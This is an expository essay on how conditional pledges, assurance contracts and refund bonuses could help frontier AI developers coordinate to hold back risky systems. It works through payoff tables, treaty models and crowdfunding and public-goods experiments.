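# Conditional Pledges and Assurance Contracts for Mutual Restraint among AI Developers

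## Why no developer wants to hold back alone

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Such a company sometimes has a system that its own staff or outsiders consider dangerous. It can hold back by keeping the finished system off the market or by stopping the training. But its rivals are usually building something similar, so a company that holds back alone loses business to them and removes only its own share of the danger.

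Conditional promises are one proposed way to get AI developers to hold back when none wants to do so alone. In a conditional pledge, a developer promises to hold back if and only if specific rivals, or a set number of them, also hold back. An assurance contract is a similar agreement that binds nobody until a set number of parties have signed, and then binds them all. Whether such promises can work depends on the incentives they have to overcome.

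### What holding back costs, and who gains

A developer that holds back spends more on testing and on research into what a system might do once it is in use, but the larger loss is usually time. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what the first company to market may gain, including customers who find it costly to switch and early access to scarce hardware, data and research talent. They also acknowledge that late entrants can learn from the front-runner's research and its market, and that some business scholars think late movers usually do better. Their argument requires only a moderate first-mover advantage, and it applies even if the race has no finishing line, because companies trying only to stay ahead of one another have the same reason to hurry.

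The benefits of caution mostly go to other people. A serious AI accident could hurt large numbers of people who never dealt with the company that caused it. Because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, it has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. When one company holds back, its rivals face a smaller risk of disaster and gain the customers it loses. A firm that gains from others' restraint without holding back itself is a free rider.

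Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make firms in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Those forces were weaker for AI when they wrote their paper.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a risky system ready for release. Each developer that holds its system back makes a shared disaster less likely, which adds 1 to the payoff of each of the five, including its own. It also loses 2.5 in business. So if *k* developers hold back, each of them gets *k* − 2.5, and each developer that releases gets *k*.

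| How many of the other four hold back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from releasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 (lone holder) | 0 (nobody holds back) |
| One | −0.5 | 1 |
| Two | 0.5 | 2 |
| Three | 1.5 | 3 |
| All four | 2.5 (everybody holds back) | 4 (lone releaser) |

In every row, a developer gets 1.5 more by releasing than by holding back. A developer that holds back loses 2.5 and creates a benefit of 5, but it gets only 1 of that benefit and its rivals get the other 4. Because the total benefit exceeds the loss, the five as a group would prefer that everyone hold back. Left to themselves, they all release, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 2.5 it would have had if all five had held back.

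Developers don't have to be reckless or badly informed to release. A chief executive can sincerely prefer the bottom-left cell to the top-right one, say so in public, and still release, because one company can't choose between those cells. It can choose only a column, and the right-hand column is always better for it.

The example is crude, since real developers differ in size and in how far ahead they are, and restraint comes in degrees. The table also includes only the five firms' own gains and losses. Including harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for joint restraint without changing what any one firm wants to do.

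### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theorists call a situation with these payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two accomplices separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both inform, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. A choice that is better whatever the others do, as informing is here, is called a dominant strategy, and for the five developers that choice is releasing.

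The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, is similar but works differently. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them take part, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter therefore prefers to hunt the stag if they expect the others to join, and a hare if they doubt it. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone hunting hares are the game's two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

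The example becomes an assurance game if a single release is enough to bring on the whole danger. Restraint is then worth nothing unless all five developers hold back, in which case it is worth 5 to each. A developer that holds back still gives up 2.5. If its four rivals all hold back, it gets 2.5 by joining them and 0 by releasing, so it joins. If even one rival releases, a developer that holds back loses 2.5.

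Askell and colleagues give a general test for when cooperation is rational, which weights each payoff by the probability that the other side cooperates. In the assurance version, holding back makes sense once a developer thinks it more likely than not that all four rivals will do so. For that to be true when the four decide independently, each has to be about 84% reliable. In the original version, however, the same test gives a loss of 1.5 from holding back at every level of trust. Even a developer certain that its rivals will hold back does better by releasing, since it then collects 4.

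The difference between the games matters because in an assurance game a believable promise is enough. A developer that believes the promise wants to keep its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must also enforce the promise. Enforcement can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a developer that releases while the other four hold back faces a penalty of more than 1.5, its payoff drops from 4 to below 2.5, and it prefers to hold back too. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, as Askell and colleagues point out, because a firm that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. They add that very fast progress in AI would weaken this effect, since there might be little time left to retaliate.

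### Which game developers are in

In July 2026, Axios took the pessimistic view in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. It models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety to catch up. In between, racing and waiting are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, so a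 firm that also cared about the damage to everyone else would be more willing to wait.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), playing unsafe earns more in each round than playing safe, whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. A player who looks only at the next round therefore has no reason to be careful. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Joint safety is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13%.

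Some writers go further and argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is already an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states should race only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if the advantage is that large, a rival might attack before the project is finished, and a loss of control would be at its most destructive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the claim that racing is the dominant strategy. Neither argument applies neatly to companies, which do not expect military attacks from competitors.

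*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which is also about states, finds that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. It also describes a case in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races on because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Assurance from the leader does not help in that case, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

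In all these models, which game the players face depends on how much of the disaster they expect to suffer themselves. Companies disagree about that, so one developer may see a stag hunt where its competitor sees a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone designing an agreement is safer assuming a prisoner's dilemma, because the worst result of being wrong is some unnecessary enforcement. If the parties wrongly assume a stag hunt, the agreement fails the first time a developer can profit from a release.

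### What makes a promise believable

The classic account of commitment is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which starts from the paradox that a party can gain power over others by giving up some of its own freedom. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" won't convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can then see that the refusal is real. Schelling points out, however, that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

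Schelling remarks that the "right" to be sued is useful to a corporation because nobody would lend to it otherwise. A binding promise is necessary wherever an agreement leaves somebody with an incentive to cheat. In the five-developer example, each firm has that incentive because it gains 1.5 by releasing.

A company that makes a conditional pledge promises to hold back if others do and threatens to release if they don't. The threat is easy to believe because the company would release anyway, so the only difficulty is getting others to believe the promise.

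Schelling's other conditions affect how a pledge should be written. A company that stakes its reputation on a pledge needs an audience that can see both the promise and whether the company kept it. The terms should leave little room for judgment, since any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment from the start. The parties may also have to base the bargain on something observable even when they care about something else. For AI developers, a promise not to release a model is therefore easier to police than a promise not to train one, because outsiders can see a product launch but not a training run. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

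A large promise can also be split into small ones. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Each fears that if it pays first, the other won't pay. If they alternate small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Developers could likewise renew a pause month by month, provided that a month's lead is not enough to decide the race.

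Each device in this field adds something that a bare promise lacks. An assurance contract takes effect only when a set number or share of developers have signed, called the activation threshold, so that no developer is bound alone. A dominant assurance contract also pays those who signed a refund bonus if the threshold is not reached. An escrowed bond is money that a developer deposits with a third party and forfeits if it breaks its promise. A trigger is the event or finding that starts or ends the duty to hold back, and an adjudicator is the third party that decides whether it has occurred. Several companies have also made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety measure, or stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. A basic if-then commitment applies regardless of what rivals do.

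### How the problem entered AI policy

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. The company wrote that it was worried about a race in the last stages before artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such systems before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

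OpenAI's promise to step aside for a value-aligned project was generous and went further than holding back, but it was weak by Schelling's standards. OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, and it left the details to later agreements and named no penalty. Outsiders also cannot observe whether a project has a better-than-even chance of success. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noted that they did not mention stepping aside. Instead, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other developers before going further, which commits the company to very little.

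Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they published their 2019 paper, which cited the Charter clause as a step a company might take against a harmful race. Their main contribution was to treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to entries in the table above: a larger gain from joint restraint (the 2.5), a smaller loss for a developer that holds back alone (the −1.5), a smaller prize for one that releases alone (the 4) and a worse result when everybody releases (the 0). Each device in this field targets at least one of these five factors.

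The idea reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and it called on governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. The letter eventually gathered over 31,000 signatures. The institute responded to the objection that others would catch up in its *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause*, arguing that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may prove uncontrollable.

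No lab paused. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote for the institute that the companies had if anything sped up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes the failure to the labs' lack of assurance that others would follow. That may be right, but this explanation fits a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs would have kept training even if they had been sure the others would pause, and the outcome in 2023 would have looked the same. The letter could not show which game the labs were in, because it gave them no way to sign on condition that others signed and set no penalty for breaking ranks. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition which, as Axios reported, acknowledged that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone. Some developers had also begun to say what they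 would do if the others did it too.

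## Contracts that bind only when enough firms have signed

A company that says it would hold back if its rivals did does not specify how many rivals must do so or who would start. An assurance contract settles both points in advance. An organiser, perhaps a foundation, a government or one of the firms, sets out what signatories must do, how many signatures the contract needs to take effect (the activation threshold) and when signing closes. In the five-developer example, signatories must keep their finished systems off the market. If the number of signatures reaches the threshold by the closing date, every signatory must hold back from the same day. Otherwise the contract lapses and all five firms, including any that signed, may release their systems.

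Signatures have to be irrevocable until the closing date. Otherwise a firm could sign, wait for others to follow and then withdraw at the last minute to profit from their restraint.

### Why signing is safe and may still not happen

The theory comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river. A lower dike is useless. Anyone who works while the others stay at home loses 100. If everyone works, each gains 900, but anyone who stays at home while the others build gains 950. People may therefore stay at home because they fear wasting their effort, as in the stag hunt, or because they hope for a free ride.

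The mayor can remove the fear of losing 100 by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. People can still gain an extra 50 by staying at home, unless the mayor says that work will start only if everyone takes part, because then the dike won't be built if anyone stays at home.

An assurance contract does the same for the developers. It removes the worst payoff in their table, the −1.5 that a firm gets if it holds back alone. With a threshold of three, a signatory gets 0 if the contract lapses, the same as without a contract, and at least 0.5 if it takes effect. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee 2012) groups such arrangements with deposit insurance and the deals on Groupon, a discount website. All of them change incentives by removing a risk, without threatening a penalty.

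Signing is safe only if the threshold is high enough. With a threshold of two, two firms could hold back while the other three release, and each of the two would lose 0.5. The philosopher David Schmidtz proposed a clause that prevents this. According to *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of his book *The Limits of Government* (1991), a signatory would owe nothing unless the others had agreed to contribute enough for the project's return to exceed that signatory's cost. Here the cost is 2.5 and the return is 1 for each firm that holds back, so the clause requires at least three signatures.

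Even when a firm can lose nothing by signing, it may gain nothing either. Suppose the threshold is five and a firm expects two others to refuse. Its own signature cannot activate the contract, so it gets 0 either way. If all five expect refusals, nobody signs, and this is an equilibrium because no firm can do better by changing its mind alone. Of the 32 ways the five firms can sign or refuse, 26 are equilibria in which the contract fails, because no single firm can activate it. One more is the equilibrium in which all five sign. The other five combinations have a single refuser and are not equilibria, because that firm would gain 2.5 by signing. For a similar contract with 25 people, Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria, and the dike is built in only one of them.

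*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) is more hopeful. In its model, neighbours pay whatever they like towards a streetlight, and a collector refunds everyone if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Both paying nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would buy the light alone. But neither can gain by paying 0.6 or more, so each can assume that the other will pay less than that. A payment of 0.4 or below could then never buy the light, while a slightly larger one might, at no risk. Once both neighbours rule out these payments, they always build the light.

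By the same reasoning, each firm should sign the five-firm contract, because signing is never worse than refusing and is better if the other four sign. This reasoning is fragile, though. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption. Tabarrok points out that pessimism becomes self-fulfilling if signing carries even a small burden, such as a walk to the town hall. A firm that expects refusals then loses a little by signing, so it refuses too. For an AI company, the burden might include lawyers' fees, the board's time and a public admission that its system could be dangerous.

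### Choosing the threshold

If a contract does activate with exactly the required number of signatures, the payoffs depend on the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | (no outsiders) | 12.5 |

All three outcomes are stable. Every signatory is pivotal, because the contract would lapse without it, so it would have got 0 if it had refused. An outsider would have been the usual 1.5 worse off if it had signed. Tabarrok observes that the public-good problem disappears when everyone is pivotal, because each person then has to pay to get the good, as with an ordinary purchase.

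If four firms sign a contract that needs only three, any one of them could have stayed out and received 3 instead of 1.5, because the contract would still bind the other three. A contract that needs three signatures therefore tends to get exactly three, and the firms that sign do much worse than the two that don't.

Someone still has to decide which three firms sign, since there are ten possible trios and every firm would rather not sign. If the firms cannot coordinate and each signs with the same probability, the only such equilibrium in which the contract has any chance of taking effect has each firm signing about 31% of the time. At least three then sign in only about 18% of cases. A low threshold gives each firm a reason to leave the signing to others, even though it looks easy to reach.

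A threshold of five removes the free ride and produces the largest total gain, but it also gives every firm a veto. Schmidtz uses the term "honest holdout" for somebody who refuses because they truly do not want the good. Among AI developers, this could be a company that thinks its rivals exaggerate the danger, and one such company is enough to defeat a contract that every firm must sign.

The organiser might respond by dropping the holdout and offering the other four a new contract. But a firm that expects a second offer can pretend to be an honest holdout, an objection raised in the review of Schmidtz's book. In the example, it refuses the five-firm contract, waits for the other four to sign without it, and collects 4 instead of 2.5. The organiser can prevent this only by making a single offer and convincing everyone that no other will follow.

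### How large a group holds together by itself

Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties shows how serious the second-offer problem is. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) concluded that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) sets out a simpler model. If *z* countries cooperate, each cooperating country gets −*c* + *dz* and each of the others gets *bz*. Setting *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 2.5 gives the payoffs in the five developers' table.

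In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then choose together what is best for them as a group, while each non-member chooses for itself. Two developers in such a treaty would release, because holding back would leave each 0.5 worse off. Three would hold back, and none would leave, because the remaining two would then release. With four members, however, each firm would gain by leaving, because the other three would still hold back and its payoff would rise from 1.5 to 3. The stable size is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which here is three.

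*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) describes the same calculation in terms of the joiner's gain, which is what a country gains by becoming the next member. The joiner's gain is 0.5 for the third developer and −1.5 each for the fourth and fifth.

Barrett's model gives a different answer from the table of thresholds because its countries cannot commit to abandoning cooperation when too few sign. Under a threshold of five, four willing firms in effect threaten to release their systems if the fifth refuses. But the fifth firm can foresee that once it has refused, the others can get 1.5 each from a new agreement and 0 from carrying out the threat. A threshold of three avoids this problem because two firms gain nothing from an agreement without a third.

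Barrett also finds that large groups hold together mainly when cooperation achieves little. If each developer lost 4.5 by holding back, instead of 2.5, all five would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If each lost 1.5, each would gain 3.5 if all five held back, but only two would join. The less each firm loses by holding back, the fewer firms a stable group needs and the more can free ride.

This result is less discouraging for companies than for governments. Barrett notes that where cooperation among firms is legal, they can write a contract that courts will enforce, so their agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing. Developers could in principle bind themselves not to sign a smaller deal if the five-firm contract fails. Their threat to release would then be believable, provided no court or regulator let them out of that commitment.

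Karp and Simon show that the pessimism depends on an assumption in earlier models about how the cost of each additional unit of effort rises. Without that assumption, a stable group can be of any size. A country has more reason to join if the existing members respond by doing more.

A contract can build in a similar response. Suppose the payoffs in the example are for a year's restraint and shrink in proportion for shorter periods. The contract could require three months from three signatories, seven months from four and a full year from five. If four others have signed, the fifth firm gets 2.5 by signing and about 2.3 by staying out. If only three others have signed, a firm gets about 0.9 by signing and 0.75 by staying out. Signing is never worse than staying out under these terms, and no single firm can block a pause, since the other four can still agree to seven months.

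This works only if each missing signatory shortens the pause sharply. If four signatories held back for eleven months, the fifth firm would get almost 3.7 by staying out. Bagnoli and Lipman find the same problem when neighbours can pay for more than one streetlight, because someone who pays less may lose only the last light, which was worth less to them than the money saved. Barrett's objection also still partly applies to the graded contract. Four signatories would prefer a full year's pause to seven months, so a holdout may expect them to extend the pause even if it doesn't sign.

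### Pledges with different conditions

An assurance contract sets one threshold for everyone, but firms may differ on how many others must take part before they hold back. Conditional pledges let each firm set its own threshold, such as "I hold back if at least *k* others do."

The organiser can work out who must hold back by starting with all the firms that have pledged and removing any whose condition fails. Each removal lowers the count for the rest, so the organiser repeats the check until no more firms drop out. Suppose four of the five developers pledge, requiring at least 2, 2, 3 and 3 others to hold back. Each of the four has three others beside it, so every condition holds, and all four hold back and get 1.5 each.

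Now suppose that one of the firms demanding three others raises its demand to four:

1. Only three other firms have pledged, so the organiser strikes out the firm that demands four.
2. Three firms are left, each with two others. This is too few for the firm that demands three.
3. Two firms are left, each with one other. Both demand two, so both drop out.

Nobody holds back, and each firm gets 0. One company's small change has undone promises that the other three never altered.

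The order of removal does not affect the result. If every condition in a group of firms would hold with only that group holding back, those conditions also hold while the whole group is on the list, so the organiser never has cause to remove a first member. The procedure therefore always ends with the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied. Network theorists use the same method when everyone has the same threshold. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes repeatedly removing everyone with too few links to those who remain, which yields the largest possible equilibrium.

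*Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* (2013) discusses an example from Schelling in which people stand in a line and each stays only while two friends stay. The people at the ends have only one friend each, so they leave, then their neighbours leave, and so on until the line is empty. Paying the two people at the ends to stay keeps everyone in place. The fifth firm could have the same effect among the developers. If it pledged to hold back whatever the others did, each of the four original firms would have four others holding back with it, which would satisfy even the most demanding. A pledge to hold back only if all four others do would also be enough, and would leave the fifth firm no worse off than before if the others dropped out.

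High demands make a group easier to break, but they also discourage free riding. In the original group, with demands of 2, 2, 3 and 3, any one firm's withdrawal leads the other three to withdraw, so the first firm to leave would get 0 instead of 1.5. If all four had demanded only two others, a firm could withdraw and get 3 while the other three kept holding back.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a repeated version in which each participant offers to contribute "if at least k agents contribute in total". Each participant has at least one risk-free offer. For the developers, an offer is risk-free if k is three or more, because a firm breaks even only when at least three hold back. If participants keep to their risk-free offers and adjust them over time, every stable outcome is efficient under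 certain assumptions about how they adjust, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Companies that pledge only once have no chance to learn and adjust in this way.

All these pledges seem circular. If each of two firms promises to start holding back only when it sees the other doing so, both can keep their word either by waiting forever or by holding back together, so the promises alone do not determine what happens. The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided this circularity in 1971 by letting only one player respond to the other. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the other player in his games could choose only a fixed action. The same arrangement among AI developers would require one of them to move first.

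A contract solves the problem by making each firm's duty depend on the other firms' pledges rather than their conduct. The organiser can count pledges before any firm has begun to hold back. The procedure then picks out one group of firms, which all start holding back on the same day. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that separate conditional commitments can be equivalent to one unconditional joint commitment, as they are once the contract activates. But the pledges must be binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* warns that pledges are "cheap talk" if the parties can go back on them.

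### Paying firms to sign

Some firms won't sign because they expect too few others to, and simultaneous activation doesn't change that. Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signatories a bonus if too few others sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) illustrates it with a donor who pays $80 towards something worth $100 to them. The donor gains $20 if enough others donate, and otherwise gets the $80 back plus a bonus.

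Even a bonus of 0.1 changes what a developer should do. The table shows its payoff from signing and then from refusing.

| Other firms that sign | Threshold of 5: sign / refuse | Threshold of 3: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| One | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| Two | 0.1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Three | 0.1 / 0 | 1.5 / 3 |
| Four | 2.5 / 0 | 2.5 / 4 |

With a threshold of five, signing is better in every row, so a firm no longer needs to guess what its rivals will do, and "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium. All five sign, the contract activates and the organiser pays no bonus. Tabarrok compares this with a guarantee to bank depositors, which can prevent a bank run without being paid out.

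With a threshold of three, a firm does better by refusing whenever at least three others sign. A larger bonus would not change this, because the organiser pays it only when the contract fails, and free riders benefit when it succeeds. Tabarrok shows more generally that if a contract needs fewer than all the firms to sign, exactly the required number sign and the rest free ride. However, if the firms cannot coordinate and each signs with the same probability, a bonus of 0.5 raises the chance of activation from about 18% to about 42%.

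If the organiser could limit the benefit to signatories, signing would be a dominant strategy at any threshold. A lower risk of disaster benefits every company, whether or not it signs, but the organiser could add a benefit it controls, such as access to shared safety research, and reserve that for signatories.

Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents dominant assurance contracts as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's view that no decentralised market could provide the right amount of a public good. In crowdfunding experiments, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that well-designed refund bonuses nearly doubled the success rate.

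### Who pays the bonus, and when it goes wrong

In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers the bonus and profits by charging every signatory if the contract succeeds. Developers that restrain themselves under a pledge give up business but pay nobody, so an organiser would need to charge a separate fee. With a threshold of five, each firm would still prefer to sign as long as the fee, charged on activation, was below 2.5. A foundation or government could also fund the bonus without expecting a return, since the public would benefit from a safer outcome too. If the developers funded it themselves, each would prefer to let its rivals contribute, which would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale.

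In theory the bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. The main expense comes from firms that will not sign. If one of the five is certain to refuse and the threshold is five, the other four can sign just to collect the bonus. The funder then pays four bonuses, gets no restraint, and pays again each time it repeats the offer. Lowering the threshold to four would solve this, because the four willing firms would activate the contract and the funder would pay nothing. But it would also reward the refuser with 4, and a firm that would otherwise have signed could pretend to be certain to refuse.

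The funder therefore needs to know how much each firm wants joint restraint. Tabarrok also considers the case where people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the group is large and the project costs nothing, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also casts doubt on whether such contracts can raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. With only five developers, an organiser could ask each one how much it values joint restraint, but could not be sure of honest answers.

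Firms that want restraint have little reason to make the contract fail on purpose. Suppose four of them sign, the fifth agrees to stay out, and they share the four bonuses. Success would have been worth 12.5 to the group, so the group gains from this plan only if each bonus is more than about 3.1, and a smaller bonus is enough to prevent it. The fifth firm would also have to trust the others to hand over its share, when it could have had 2.5 by signing.

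The bonus does not prevent failure when the firms don't want the contract to succeed. If holding back reduced each developer's payoff by 6 instead of 2.5, every firm would end up with −1 even if all of them held back. Tabarrok shows that such a contract falls one signature short. Four developers would sign because they expected the fifth to refuse, and the fifth would refuse because its signature would bind them all. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* similarly worries that people with no interest in a crowdfunded project may pledge just for the bonus and then try to sabotage the project. A developer could do the same and also get good publicity for signing. A funder can limit the damage by keeping the bonus small and by refusing to repeat an offer that has failed by one signature.

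## How threshold pledges have performed in experiments and in practice

In theory, a small refund bonus is enough to get everyone to sign a contract that needs every signature, and a contract that needs fewer signatures gets exactly the number it needs. Economists have tested these predictions in experiments where volunteers play for money. Environmental treaties provide a less controlled test, because almost all of them take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them.

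### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment on refund bonuses. Players offered money towards a shared project, and if the project failed, each player received a bonus proportional to their offer. In theory, nobody collects a bonus if the bonuses total less than the project's net value. Cason and Zubrickas found that players responded to the bonuses as predicted, but with the systematic deviations expected of people who usually, but not always, choose the better option.

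*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a later experiment that shows how much those deviations matter. In it, 280 Purdue University students played in groups of ten. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. Even the least valuable project was worth 469 to its group, so all were worth funding. Each campaign lasted two minutes. Students could pledge any amount at any time and see everyone else's pledges, but could not withdraw their own.

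| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall when they failed | Campaigns in which one contributor became pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 65% |
| 20% of any pledge | 60.5% | 29 | 94% |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 89% |

The early bonus raised the success rate by about half, less than the near-doubling that Tabarrok's 2026 explainer mentions. Bonuses also changed how campaigns failed. Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed, and more than a fifth of the students in failed campaigns pledged nothing. With a bonus on every pledge, fewer than a tenth of students in failed campaigns pledged nothing, and these campaigns typically fell just short. Students waited for one another until the last few seconds and then misjudged how much was still needed. They did this more as they gained experience, so success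 rates fell over the session.

Campaigns that paid the bonus only on early pledges reached 234 of the required 300 by the halfway point, compared with 165 when every pledge qualified. The two schemes' final success did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the early bonus cost the organiser less. AI developers would also delay signing, since each would like to see who else has signed, so an organiser could pay the bonus only to firms that sign in the first few weeks.

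The experiment gives less support to the idea that a tiny bonus is enough, since fewer campaigns succeeded when Cason and colleagues cut the bonus from 20% to 10%. In the five-developer example, holding back costs each firm 2.5, so a 20% bonus would be 0.5. If a contract that needed five signatures got only four, the funder would owe 2 in total. Real frontier developers have billions in sales at stake, so a fifth of the cost would be more than most foundations could risk.

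In an experiment, *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019) found that bonuses substantially raise the success rate when contributors can choose among several projects, which would matter if developers faced competing pause proposals. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, and their experiment supports this. A hesitant developer could likewise take a large bonus as a sign that a well-informed funder expected the others to sign.

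### Letting each player name a condition

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the conditional pledge itself in fixed groups of five, the same size as the group in the five-developer example. The 195 participants, mostly students in Heidelberg, played 20 rounds. In each round a player could keep 10 points or invest them, and each investment paid 6 points to each of the five players. Investing left the player 4 points worse off and gave the other four players 24 points in total. Two investors were enough for both to end up better off than if nobody invested, whereas the developer example requires three.

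In some groups, players chose only whether to invest. In the others, each player said how many other investors they required, from zero to four, or refused to invest. A computer then found the largest set of investors whose conditions were all met.

Both versions began with similar levels of investment. Investment then declined in the groups without conditions, as it usually does in such games, but held steady or rose in the groups with them. Over the last ten rounds, 93% of players with conditions invested, compared with 60% of those without. In a harder setting, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and players knew whether they themselves would gain but not whether the others would. Among players who stood to gain, the corresponding rates were 81% and 53%. Reischmann and Oechssler also report significantly higher contributions under the conditional mechanism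 in both settings.

In the simpler version, at least four of the five players invested in every one of the last four rounds, but the fifth did not always join them. An outcome with four investors and one free rider can be stable. If four players each agree to invest only if three others do, and the fifth refuses, no investor gains by changing its condition and the fifth has no reason to join.

In the harder version, investment collapsed in some groups near the end. A few players tried to free ride on the others' cooperation, and their withdrawal meant that everyone else's conditions were no longer met. A single firm could set off the same unravelling among the developers. Reischmann attributes the collapse partly to mistakes, since the players who withdrew also hurt themselves.

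The theory also predicted where groups would end up better than how they would get there. It assumes that players stick to offers that can never leave them worse off than they are now, but only about half of the offers met that standard. Of the 20 groups with conditions, 14 settled on a steady outcome, which was efficient in every case. They took about ten rounds of trial and error to get there.

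### Groups that refuse to carry free riders

An organiser also has to choose a threshold, and the evidence favours requiring everyone to join. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people in groups of six for 20 rounds. Each group first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and players could see each other's current votes. Players then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see whether the agreement depended on their choice.

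In half the groups, all six contributions were useful. These groups usually voted to require all six members, and when they did, the agreement formed 95% of the time. Across all rounds, some agreement formed 85% of the time, and the players earned 87.5% of the maximum possible. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with 22% to 60.5% in three earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no membership rule.

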